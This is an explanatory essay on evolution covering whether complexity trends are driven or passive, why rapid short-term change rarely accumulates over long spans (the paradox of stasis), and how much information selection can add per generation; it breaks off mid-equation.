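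They then compared seven models of how these values had evolved. In one, complexity follows a random walk. Another adds a steady upward push. The other five include, for at least part of the family tree, a pull towards a preferred value:

expected change = α(θ − x).

Here x is the present complexity, θ is the preferred value and α is the strength of the pull towards it. If θ is 5, x is 3 and α is 0.1, complexity rises by 0.2 on average at the next step, and the average rise shrinks as x approaches 5. This kind of trend stops unless θ changes.

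The best model had two such changes. One came with the cynodonts, the group that includes mammals and their closest extinct relatives, in the late Permian, more than 250 million years ago. A smaller one came in the Cretaceous with the northern placental mammals, which include horses, rabbits and antelopes. Jones and colleagues scored the models by how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. For complexity, the others trailed the best model by these amounts:

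| Model | Points behind the best |
|---|---|
| Two shifts, where backbone regions became more different | 0 |
| One preferred value throughout | 5.6 |
| Two shifts, where new backbone regions appeared | 5.8 |
| One shift, at the origin of mammals | 12.2 |
| A pull before mammals, a random walk afterwards | 23.7 |
| Random walk throughout | 80.0 |
| Steady upward trend | 84.8 |

A gap of 5.6 points gives a model about 6% as much support as the best one, and a gap of 80 leaves it with almost none. The best model had an advantage, because its two shifts came from the same group's earlier work on vertebral measurements. The exact places of the shifts are therefore less certain than the failure of the random walk and the steady trend, whose gaps are far too large for this advantage to explain. The random walk also had no lower limit, so it only approximates Gould's argument.

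Jones and colleagues suggest that selection for stamina caused the shifts. A running lizard bends from side to side and uses the same trunk muscles to run and to breathe, which makes it hard to do both at once. A muscular diaphragm removed this conflict in the ancestors of mammals and may have let different parts of the backbone serve different functions. Fossil cynodonts show several signs of heavier breathing and a more active life. Among living mammals, vertebral complexity also rises with resting metabolism and body temperature, but after allowing for relatedness between species, metabolism accounts for only 13% of the variation and temperature for 22%. The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are too weak to confirm it.

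In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) used a much larger sample of 1,136 living species and a different measure. They counted the vertebrae in the neck, chest and lower back, and gave higher scores to backbones whose vertebrae were spread more evenly across these regions. The southern long-nosed armadillo has 7, 9 and 5, for an evenness score of 0.97 out of 1. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 6, 23 and 3 and scores 0.69, despite having 11 more vertebrae.

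They estimated the scores of ancestral species from the family tree and examined the change along every branch. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, as expected from a driven trend. But in the skewness test, only 25 to 32% of the skew came from within subgroups, so passive processes seemed to matter more. The rate of change also varied so much between branches that a single random walk fitted the data badly. The sample contains no fossils, which weakens the ancestor–descendant counts. These counts are meant to detect a trend, but estimates of ancestors based only on living species are least reliable when there is one.

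The two studies mostly answer different questions. Jones and colleagues ask what kind of process could produce the shapes of vertebrae over a history that began long before mammals, while Li and colleagues ask in which direction the numbers of vertebrae changed within living groups. Whales show how much the two measures can differ. Li and colleagues rank them among the mammals with the most complex backbones, because many whales have similar numbers of vertebrae in the chest and the lower back. Jones and colleagues left whales out and noted that whale vertebrae are highly uniform in shape.

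The counts could therefore have a mild upward bias while shape changes in large steps. Some disagreement remains about living mammals, because McShea had earlier compared them with stand-ins for their ancestors and found that vertebral complexity increased as often as it decreased. His measures depended on shape, so the evidence for a partly driven trend within living mammals comes mainly from counting vertebrae.

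### The zero-force law

McShea later argued, with the philosopher Robert Brandon, that complexity tends to rise even without selection. Under their zero-force evolutionary law, diversity and complexity increase on average unless selection or a constraint prevents it. *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* gives their definition of complexity as the number of types of parts, or how different the parts are from one another, regardless of whether the parts do anything useful.

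Much like the random walkers, identical parts drift apart because there are many more ways for them to differ than to match. Suppose two vertebrae start out identical, and at each step, each one randomly lengthens or shortens by 0.1 mm. Their average squared difference grows by 0.02 mm² per step. After 100 steps it is 2 mm², so the typical difference is about 1.4 mm.

The main difficulty is that the law describes what happens without constraints or selection. *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* points out that organisms are seldom, if ever, free of either, which McShea and Brandon accept. The same genes shape neighbouring vertebrae, so one mutation often alters several together and leaves the differences between them small. Selection also removes animals whose vertebrae fit together badly. Jones and colleagues included the steady upward trend model partly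 to represent this law, and it came last. The law is still useful as a baseline, because it implies that growing differences between parts are not, on their own, evidence of selection.

The theory of constructive neutral evolution describes another way complexity can arise without being selected for. According to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, neutral mutations can add useless structures that later become tied to useful ones. For example, a protein might stick to an enzyme without helping it. If a later mutation weakens the enzyme and the attached protein happens to hold it together, the cell can no longer lose either. The system now has two necessary parts instead of one but works no better than before. The paper reports no consensus on whether to favour these explanations or those based on selection, and suggests that each may operate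 at a different scale.

### Major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry took a different approach in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), a book that *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* quotes as being about how and why complexity has increased. In many of their transitions, units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals, and solitary insects into colonies. (Some transitions also changed how evolution searches for improvements.)

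In 2000 the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach divided the history of life into six "megatrajectories": the path from life's origin to the last common ancestor of everything now alive, the diversification of bacteria and their relatives, complex cells, many-celled bodies, life on land, and technological intelligence. They accepted that organisms spread without much direction within each stage. But each stage added organisms that obtained resources in new ways, so Knoll and Bambach saw a clear direction in the growing range of ways to live.

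The order of the stages is weaker evidence of a direction than it looks. Many-celled bodies cannot come before cells, so even an undirected process would produce those two in that order. The list was also chosen in hindsight, since it follows the lineages that led to something new and ignores the far larger number that remained bacteria. Complex cells of our kind seem to have arisen only once, so we cannot say how likely they were. Many-celled life is better evidence because it arose repeatedly in separate lineages. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex.

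### Convergence and contingency

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris sees convergence, the independent evolution of similar features, as evidence that evolution has a direction. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, although their common ancestor had no such eye. Conway Morris argues that there are few good solutions to the problems organisms face, so separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones, and that something like human intelligence was probably bound to appear.

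Gould emphasised contingency, the dependence of each outcome on a long chain of unpredictable earlier events. He thought that if the history of life ran again from the start, the results would be quite different and would almost certainly not include humans. In horses, for example, one lineage, *Nannippus*, became dwarfed. If it had been the only survivor, textbooks might have used horses to illustrate a trend towards small size.

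Biologists agree that both convergence and contingency occur, but dispute which has mattered more. Convergence is stronger evidence when the lineages are independent, but they often inherit the same developmental genes and so start with similar options. For example, some *Heliconius* butterflies separately evolved matching wing patterns through changes controlled by the same genes.

Frequent convergence would show that evolution is partly predictable, but not that it has one overall direction. Manatees and golden moles both have long chests and very short lower backs. Li and colleagues link this to stability while swimming in manatees and to shock absorption while burrowing in golden moles. Convergence can also run in opposite directions, since octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, while cave fish have repeatedly lost theirs.

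### Functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Michael Wong and colleagues proposed a law of increasing functional information, which they apply to physical and symbolic systems as well as to life. Functional information is essentially Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits, with configurations ranked by how well they perform a given function.

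According to the proposed law, this quantity rises when many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. It can rise because selection becomes more demanding. If the share of molecules that bind a target strongly enough to survive drops from one in 1,024 to one in 4,096, it rises from 10 bits to 12. It can also rise because there are more possible configurations. If the number of possible molecules doubles while the number that work stays the same, it rises by one bit.

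Root-Bernstein objected that the phrase "selection for" does not match how selection works in evolutionary biology. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) call this a matter of semantics. They agree that biological selection consists of uneven survival and reproduction, and they deny that their law requires an agent steering nature towards a goal. They also argue that simple things can remain common even as complexity increases.

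That reply seems adequate, but a more serious limitation is that the law applies only to the function under selection. In the yeast experiment, the cells grew better while the virus inside them lost its toxin, so functional information rose for growth and fell for killing competitors. Judging whether the total had risen would require a complete list of functions and a way to weigh them against each other. The law therefore describes a local direction, and a trend follows only if selection continues to favour the same function. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* claims much more when it takes the law to mean that life progresses towards greater integration and coordination.

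### Entropy production and life histories

Entropy rises as energy spreads out and becomes less available for work. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy (S) tends not to fall (dS/dt ≥ 0). Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, proposes that evolution involves a tendency for the *rate* of entropy production to increase as well (d²S/dt² ≥ 0). He compares the difference to that between a cyclist who moves forward and one who also speeds up. In his account, organisms, like hurricanes, exist because of differences in energy and use those differences up. Evolution adds new ways of tapping energy, which would explain why life seems to become more complex.

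Entropy production is easier to quantify than complexity, but Lineweaver acknowledges that there is no general principle for systems far from equilibrium, such as organisms. He also notes that entropy production rises and falls with the supply of usable energy. Selection acts on reproduction, so a bacterium that produces more offspring from the same sugar may beat a more wasteful rival. Life's total entropy production could rise without selection for it, simply because there is more life or because some lineage finds a new source of energy.

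Veit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of life histories, the schedules by which organisms grow, survive and reproduce. By their measure, an organism is more complex if it has more ways to leave offspring and several of them contribute substantially. Many salmon breed once and die, whereas the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* can reproduce with or without sex and can return from its mature form to an immature one. They believe that this kind of complexity has increased since life began, and that the increase explains why so many biologists thought they saw progress.

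They propose a research programme but do not test for such an increase. Their examples also show selection removing complexity. Where few individuals survive to breed a second time, selection can favour putting all reproductive effort into one season, and long-lived plants have given rise to annuals this way, sometimes quite quickly. A comparison across many species could show whether the increases outnumber such losses.

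### Which increases need selection to explain them

Across life as a whole, the maximum size and complexity of organisms have clearly risen, while the simplest organisms have remained abundant. Undirected spread is enough to explain that pattern, but not why complex organs work. It might give an animal many kinds of tissue, whereas an eye that forms an image requires selection to preserve useful changes over many generations, even if the lineages that gained eyes were balanced by others that became simpler.

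Within particular groups, the record is mixed. Jones and colleagues note that the number of cell types in animals rose as the major groups appeared, then levelled off within them. The number of bones in the vertebrate skull has fallen, especially on the line to mammals. The strongest case of a driven increase comes from crustaceans, whose pairs of limbs became more specialised in many lineages in parallel. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports another driven increase in the DNA of photosynthetic bacteria, even though bacteria are Gould's standard example of organisms that stayed near the minimum level of complexity.

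A driven trend doesn't necessarily mean that selection favoured complexity, because the zero-force law also predicts parallel increases. Selection is the better explanation when the increases coincide with new ways of life, or when the differences between parts are useful. This applies to the crustaceans' specialised limbs, and to the steps in the mammalian backbone if the stamina hypothesis is right. Even then, Jones and colleagues accept that the removal of an old constraint may have contributed.

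The distinction between driven and passive trends also matters for intelligence. McShea pointed out that if a driven trend raised intelligence across the primates, we could reasonably expect it to continue. If the trend was passive, a species far from the lower limit, such as ours, would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. We cannot tell which kind of trend it was from human ancestry alone, because the ancestors of the most intelligent species will mostly show intelligence increasing over time in either case. A fair test has to include the primates whose brains stayed the same size or shrank.

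## Why does fast evolution so often produce little lasting change?

Horses showed no significant change in size for their first 35 million years, yet a drought can alter the beaks of a finch population within two years. Biologists call this contrast the paradox of stasis. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* points out that "stasis" is relative here, meaning that evolution over millions of years is slower than short-term rates would lead us to expect. The contrast arises partly from how biologists calculate rates and partly from how often selection changes direction.

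### Darwins and haldanes

In 1973 Peter and Rosemary Grant began a long study of the finches on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1977 left few seeds, and the birds soon ate the small, soft ones. Only birds with deep beaks could crack the large, hard seeds that remained. About 85% of the medium ground finches died. Average beak depth was 9.42 mm before the drought and 9.96 mm among the survivors.

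The breeder's equation predicts how much of this 0.54 mm difference the next generation would inherit. The heritability of beak depth in these birds is about three quarters, so the average should have risen by about 0.4 mm. The chicks that hatched in 1978 grew beaks about 4% deeper than those of the population before the drought, which is close to the prediction.

The darwin, a unit that J. B. S. Haldane proposed, measures proportional change per million years:

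rate in darwins = ln(later average ÷ earlier average) ÷ millions of years.

For the finches, ln(1.04) is about 0.039 and two years is 0.000002 million years, so the rate is about 20,000 darwins. At that rate, a beak 1 cm deep would be a metre deep in about 230 years.

The other common unit, the haldane, is a change of one standard deviation per generation. The standard deviation of beak depth was about 0.9 mm, so a rise of 0.4 mm in one generation is about 0.44 haldanes. This unit measures change relative to the existing variation in the population, which is what selection acts on.

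### Rates fall as the interval grows

In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared 521 measured rates and found that the longer the interval, the lower the rate. Multiplying his average rates by the average intervals gives a rough idea of how much change they involved:

| Source of the measurements | Average interval | Average rate (darwins) | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection experiments | 3.7 years | 58,700 | 24% |
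| Colonisation of new places | 170 years | 370 | 6% |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 8,200 years | 3.7 | 3% |
| Fossils | 3.8 million years | 0.08 | 36% |

The fastest rate is about 700,000 times the slowest, but the amounts of change differ only about twelvefold.

A trait that keeps reversing would produce this pattern. Suppose a beak 10 mm deep becomes 0.4 mm deeper one year, 0.4 mm shallower the next, and keeps alternating. Measured over one year, it evolves at about 39,000 darwins. Over 101 years the net change is still 0.4 mm, so the rate is about 390 darwins, and over a million and one years it is 0.04. Over any even number of years the rate is zero. The beak changes by the same amount every year, but the measured rate is lower over longer periods because the changes cancel out.

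On a log-log plot of evolutionary rate against the time interval over which it is measured, a trait that fluctuates around a fixed value gives a line with a slope of −1. A trait that changes steadily in one direction gives a flat line. A random walk gives a slope of −1/2, because its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. Thomas Hansen's *Three modes of evolution* (2024) reports a robust slope of −1 in fossil time series, which implies that evolutionary changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. On still longer timescales, the slope shifts towards −1/2.

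### How much of the pattern is an artefact

Measured rates of evolution can fall over longer intervals even when the evolutionary process stays the same, because each rate is a change divided by its interval. If a researcher's measurements of a beak are off by 1%, the error alone adds about 10,000 darwins to the rate over one year but only 0.01 over a million years. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise Leads to the Perceived Increase in Evolutionary Rates*, argue that errors of this kind explain the pattern across ecological and evolutionary datasets. When they shuffled the amounts of change at random among the intervals, the curves looked essentially the same as the real ones. They think smaller, younger groups of species appear to evolve faster for the same reason.

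*Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) shows how hard it is to avoid a negative slope when plotting evolutionary rates against the time interval over which they are measured. On logarithmic axes, this slope equals the slope of change against time, minus one. Rates would rise with the interval only if change accelerated, which few known processes could sustain for long. The paper also reports a negative slope for changes within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish. Those changes cannot be evolution from one generation to the next, yet their slope was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1.

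This is a strong objection to treating falling rates as evidence that evolution slows down, but it does not remove the paradox. Shuffling works only because the amount of change is so weakly related to the length of the interval, and that weak relationship still needs explaining. De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting the amount of change directly against time, which avoids dividing by time. When they did this for vertebrate body size, change was largely unrelated to time except over the longest intervals. Measurement error cannot explain the change in the finches either, because the Grants had ringed individual birds and knew which ones survived.

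The slopes are also poor evidence about causes. A slope of −1/2 can result from a random walk by either the population or the trait value that selection favours. Hansen proposed that the slope is near 0 over short intervals, then becomes −1 and later −1/2 as the intervals lengthen. De Lisle and Svensson tested this on vertebrate body size and instead found slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23. A line with seven bends also fitted the data far better than one with two.

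### Selection that keeps changing direction

Field studies can record these reversals as they happen. In 1983 exceptional rain on Daphne Major produced a glut of small seeds, and over the next two years medium ground finches with small beaks survived better. By the time another severe drought came in 2003 and 2004, a larger species of finch had settled on the island and was eating the large seeds. This drought favoured small beaks, so a forecast based on the 1977 drought, which had favoured large ones, would have been wrong.

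Between 1972 and 2001, the medium ground finch and the cactus finch each changed several times in body size and beak shape, but neither simply returned to where it had started. In 2002 the Grants concluded that nobody could have predicted in 1972 how either species would look in 2001.

The traditional explanation for stasis is stabilising selection, which favours individuals with intermediate traits over those at either extreme. Stroud, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection maintains distinct species phenotypes in an ecological community*, looked for it in four species of anole lizard living side by side in Florida. They repeatedly caught and measured the lizards and related each animal's build to its survival. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the study covered three generations.

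When data from all the periods were pooled, each species sat close to its own fitness peak, as expected under stabilising selection. But within individual periods, stabilising selection was extremely rare. James Stroud told Georgia Tech that selection often reversed completely from one year to the next, and that these changes effectively cancelled out. In other periods, there was no detectable selection. The study shows that a steady average can hide strong selection in opposite directions, but three generations are too few to show what keeps a species the same for a million years.

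### When change begins to last

Estes and Arnold (2007), in *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, asked which kinds of selection could explain both the short and the long records. They used 2,639 measurements that Gingerich compiled from 44 sources, covering intervals of up to ten million generations. Populations changed only about 10% more over an interval ten times as long. On average, they diverged by 0.84 standard deviations per million generations, or about 0.0000008 haldanes. The finches changed roughly half a million times faster after the 1977 drought.

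They compared these data with six models, taking realistic values for heritability, selection and population size from living populations. Under genetic drift alone, the variance among populations that share an ancestor is

variance = h²σ²t ÷ N.

Here σ² is the variance of the trait within a population, t is the number of generations and N is the effective population size. With a heritability of 0.4 and an N of 1,000, the typical change is about 0.06 standard deviations after ten generations and 20 after a million. The first figure is too small to match the data and the second is far too large. A model in which the best trait value moves steadily in one direction also fails to match the data, because even at a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation, the best value would move 100 standard deviations in a million generations.

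In the model that worked, the best value jumps once, by no more than about six standard deviations, and then stays put. The population soon reaches the new value and stops changing. Estes and Arnold use the single jump to represent any number of smaller movements within fixed limits. They link those limits to the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson's idea of an adaptive zone, a way of life that restricts what an organism can be like. For example, a bat or a bird that hunts flying insects must still be able to fly.

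The philosopher Jonathan Kaplan objects that this identifies a pattern but leaves its causes open. In *The Paradox of Stasis and the Nature of Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (2008), he denies that the models reveal the processes behind stasis, although their authors believed they did. The lizard evidence supports him, because a best value that looks fixed over many years can result from short periods in which selection pushed in different directions. A model that fits the long record may therefore reveal little about what happened from year to year.

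*The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) brought together about 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. Over intervals shorter than a million years, body size often changed quickly, but the changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Over intervals from one million to 360 million years, species became steadily more different. The best model combined small fluctuations with rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest these bursts were permanent moves to new adaptive zones.

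A million years is a rough scale, not a threshold. In De Lisle and Svensson's analysis of the same data, change begins to increase with time at about 72,000 years. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011), was unconvinced by the proposed explanation and wanted tests on traits other than body size.

Later studies of body size also found rare jumps. Michael Landis and a colleague modelled 66 groups of vertebrates and estimated about one jump every ten million years, according to TheScienceBreaker's *The sudden sprints of evolution*. In *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2026) found 2,408 large shifts among 21,374 vertebrate species, on about 6% of the branches of the family trees. Size rose in 53% of the shifts and fell in 47%, so even the lasting changes had only a slight bias towards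 larger bodies.

The median shift multiplied body size by 1.35 per million years. At that rate, about 0.3 darwins, a 1 kg animal would gain 350 g in a million years. The total change was not much larger on long branches than on moderately long ones, which suggests that most branches had a single event followed by a long period of little change. If so, the shift itself was much faster than 0.3 darwins, because that figure is an average over the whole branch.

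*Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* offers a different reason for the rarity of bursts. If the best value of a trait often moves further than a population can follow, most populations facing a large move die out. Living species, and most of those with good fossil records, would then come disproportionately from lineages whose surroundings stayed fairly stable. This could explain why bursts are rare in the long record even if large environmental changes were common.

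### Twelve populations in a constant environment

The *E. coli* experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 is designed to keep conditions constant. The bacteria live in flasks at a constant temperature, with glucose as their limiting food, and they do not have sex. Each population grows a hundredfold after each daily transfer, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, generations. Six of the twelve populations started from a variant whose colonies have a different colour on a test plate, so the experimenters can tell evolved bacteria from the ancestor when the two compete. A fitness of 1.3 means the evolved bacteria double 1.3 times for every doubling of the ancestor.

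In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for how average fitness rises. One has a ceiling:

w = 1 + At ÷ (t + B).

As the number of generations, t, increases, fitness approaches 1 + A. The other is a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly:

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ.

With estimates of about 0.095 for a and 0.005 for b, fitness is 1.45 after 10,000 generations, 1.69 after 50,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. It therefore improves about fifteen times as much in the first 10,000 generations as between generations 50,000 and 60,000.

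Both curves can fit the early data fairly well, so prediction was the better test. When Wiser and his colleagues fitted each curve to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the curve with a ceiling gave predictions that were too low. Lenski and others extended the record to 60,000 generations in 2015, and the power law still fitted better.

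None of this proves that improvement could continue for ever. The same power law gives a fitness of only about 4.7 after 2.5 billion generations, which would take the experiment a million years, and a ceiling could lie anywhere beyond the range of the data. (Some populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, which affected how fast they improved.)

In 2009 Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues sequenced genomes from one population and found that mutations had accumulated at a nearly constant rate for 20,000 generations while the gains in fitness shrank, so the slowdown did not come from a lack of genetic change. In 2024 Alejandro Couce and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the genomes of bacteria from different stages of the experiment. The share of harmful disruptions barely changed over 50,000 generations, but disruptions with large benefits became much rarer. A population closer to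 a fitness peak has fewer large improvements left, so the same amount of genetic change raises its fitness less.

### How quickly a population can follow its target

The bacteria could build on old improvements because the conditions that favoured those improvements did not change. In the wild, how much progress lasts depends on how long selection favours the same trait value and how fast the population can approach it. In Russell Lande's 1976 model, where the best trait value jumps, the population closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each generation, and that fraction is proportional to the genetic variance.

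Suppose the best value of a trait moves by 1 mm. A population with little genetic variation closes 2% of the remaining gap each generation, and one with five times as much variation closes 10%. After ten generations, the first has moved 0.18 mm and the second 0.65 mm. If the best value then moves back, the more variable population has further to return. If it instead stays in place for 200 generations, the populations move 0.98 mm and 1.00 mm, so by then the extra variation makes almost no difference.

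This is why heritability hardly mattered in most of Estes and Arnold's models, which gave similar long-run predictions for almost any value between 0.001 and 0.999. It is therefore surprising that Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, found that genetic variation does predict divergence. They measured a trait's evolvability, its capacity to produce useful heritable variation, by its additive genetic variance. In data on fossils and living populations, more evolvable traits differed more among populations and, to a lesser extent, among species.

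Holstad and colleagues considered several explanations and favoured one based on fluctuating selection. If the best value of a trait keeps moving quickly around a stable average, populations with more variation follow each movement further, as in the ten-generation example, so they are further apart at any moment. On this account, evolvability predicts how far populations stray from their long-term averages, but more variation need not shift those averages.

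Stroud, who was not involved in Holstad's study, suggested to Georgia Tech that the influence could also run the other way, with repeated changes in selection increasing a trait's genetic variation. Pagel and colleagues also see the environment as the main cause. In their data, shifts in body size were about 25% larger in water than on land, and about 15% larger on land than in the air. Mammals that moved into the sea had shifts about as large as those of fish, and bats had shifts like those of birds. Variation within populations followed the same order, which could mean either that greater variation allowed larger shifts or that selection is less restrictive in water. Pagel and colleagues prefer the second explanation because even the largest shifts were small compared with what the available variation could have produced. Their explanation seems better over millions of years, since even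 a population with little variation has time to evolve as far as one with more.

If the best value kept moving in one direction, more of a population's speed would turn into lasting change, as long as the population survived. Christophe Pélabon, one of Holstad's co-authors, expects climate change to have this effect. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Unlocking the secrets of evolution* (2024), he explains that conditions used to fluctuate around fairly stable averages, but those averages are now moving, mostly in one direction. He is unsure how well species will be able to keep up.

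## How much improvement can selection add in each generation?

How well a species can keep up with a changing climate depends partly on how many deaths it can withstand. A population that loses too many members in each generation will die out, which seems to limit how fast a species can improve. Early estimates put this limit at about one bit of information per generation for a whole species. Later work found that the limit can be much higher, but also that a population can undergo a lot of selection and gain almost nothing.

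### The cost of selection

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. Imagine a population of bacteria in which a new version has reached a frequency of *p*, and in each generation a share *s* of the bacteria without it die because they lack it. These deaths make up *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first by the second shows that each unit of increase costs 1/*p* in deaths, whatever the value of *s*. Over the whole replacement,

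deaths = N × ln(1 ÷ p₀),

where N is the population size and p₀ is the starting frequency. If one cell in 10,000 has the new version at the start, the total is about 9.2 times the population size. Stronger selection makes the replacement faster but doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

Haldane thought that replacing one gene variant with another often required a total number of deaths about 30 times the population size. If a species can lose a tenth of each generation to this selection, one replacement takes about 300 generations. Replacing many genes at once doesn't obviously help, because the deaths for all of them count towards the same limit. If each of ten genes halved the number of survivors, only one individual in 1,024 would be left.

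In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed Haldane's cost of selection in bits. When a gene version spreads from one cell in 10,000 to all of them, selection has narrowed the population to a ten-thousandth of its original range, which takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. Haldane's 9.2 is the same quantity calculated with the natural logarithm. Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation for a population that doubles each generation and then loses half its members.

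Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* illustrates the limit on selection with two parents who have 16 offspring. If the population is stable, 2 of the 16 survive to breed. That is one in eight, so selection can apply at most 3 bits, or fewer if some of the deaths are due to chance. Larger families raise the limit only slowly, since 10 bits would require 2,048 offspring.

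Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting types instead of individuals. To gain log N of information about its environment, a population must lose about N types. For example, a population that goes from 1,024 types to only the best one gains 10 bits and loses 1,023 types. He adds that organisms can never hold more information than the environment that selects them contains.

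In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates a limit he first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has *n* offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation in the long run. He counts information in visible traits, not in DNA. A species gains one bit if an even mix of blue and brown eyes becomes all blue, or if the spread of its body weights halves. The limit covers all traits together, so gains in the brain count towards the same total as gains in the immune system and every other trait.

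Worden allows for brief exceptions. If moles lost their eyes because a single gene switched off eye development, but kept the other genes for making eyes, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

### MacKay's faster limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sexual species improve much faster. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies.

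If 10,000 sites are set at random, the average genome has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good sites. If the survivors reproduce asexually, further progress depends on new mutations, and MacKay found that the population gains at most roughly one bit per generation. If they reproduce sexually, the offspring have the same average as their parents, but recombination restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can add nearly as much again. With sexual reproduction, the gain per generation is therefore on the order of √G, where G is the number of sites, or about 10,000 for a genome with 100 million sites.

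Killing half the population can fix 40 sites, which may seem surprising because it is only one bit of selection. In the comments on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the computer engineer Wei Dai offered a similar puzzle. Alice has to take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and knows none of the answers. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends her the answer to one question, she can expect to score 50.5. If he instead tells her whether most of the answers are "true" or "false", and she gives that answer every time, she can expect about 54.

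A correct answer can carry much less than one bit of information. When Alice has a 54% chance of being right on each question, each answer carries only about 0.005 bits, so the whole test carries less than half a bit. Likewise, the first round of selection in the 10,000-site example gives each site a 50.4% chance of being good, which also adds up to less than half a bit across all the sites.

However, some of the difference between MacKay and Kimura remains, because the information in a small bias grows with the square of the bias. Later rounds add about 30 good sites each, since selection narrows the spread a little. After ten rounds the average genome has about 5,320 good sites. If the population is large and the sites recombine freely, this amounts to about 30 bits, whereas Kimura's limit would have allowed only 10.

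### Do genes add up?

MacKay's result depends on his assumption that fitness is additive, meaning that each good site helps by the same amount whatever the other sites are. Worden calls this assumption absurd. A protein works only if it folds correctly, which depends on how its parts fit together, so swapping bad sites for good ones one at a time, in any order, won't steadily improve it. Cells also rely on chains of chemical reactions that fail if any step fails. In Worden's view, fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

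He also objects to MacKay's measure of information because only someone who already knew which sites were good could count them. The objection is reasonable, but the calculation above shows that a sexual population can exceed one bit per generation even with a standard measure.

The objection about products is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and a product gives the same ranking as the sum of the logarithms. If each good site raised fitness by 1% instead of a fixed amount, the same individuals would survive. Worden has a better case when parts are useless without one another, as in a new organ. But many traits, such as height, depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, a pattern that Hledík and colleagues note is common in surveys of whole genomes. Adding up the effects is a fair approximation for these traits.

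Worden supports his limit with the example of a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It could evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2% and taking about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The whole organ would take about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. He can't think of a way for sex to speed this up, and he seems right if each stage is useless without the previous one. But ten independent improvements could spread through a sexual population at the same time and be combined by recombination, making the rate about ten times as high.

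Dai pointed out that the 1995 derivation leaves recombination out of its central calculation and offers only a plausibility argument to cover it. Worden accepts that his mathematics was not rigorous.

He uses the limit to argue that the human brain contains little new design. Animals with brains have existed for perhaps 100 million generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain, no animal brain could contain more than about 10 million bits of design. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last two million years, less than 1% of that time, so he concludes that it is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains. This may be true, but his argument depends on the speed limit being correct.

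### Information as a departure from drift

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit by comparing what happens to a population under selection with what would happen without it. They measure the information that selection has put into the population by its relative entropy, as in free fitness, but count it in bits:

D = Σ ψ × log₂(ψ ÷ φ),

where ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection, φ is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. In the free-fitness example, where selection raised the better version's share from a half to three quarters, D is 0.19 bits. If selection guarantees the better version, D is 1 bit. A DNA site at which selection always produces the same one of the four bases holds 2 bits.

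They apply this measure to the make-up of populations, to individual genomes and to traits. The information in traits can't exceed the information in genomes, which can't exceed the information in the population, so a limit for populations also holds for traits.

The cost of selection in one generation is

C = Σ x × w × log₂ w.

Here *x* is the share of the population that has a given genotype, and *w* is that genotype's relative fitness. If only an eighth of the population breeds, those individuals have a relative fitness of 8, and the cost is 3 bits. The example of the family with 16 offspring also gave 3 bits, but that figure was the population's gain rather than its cost. If half the population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9, the cost is only 0.007 bits.

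The limit on the information gained in one generation is

gain ≤ k × N × C,

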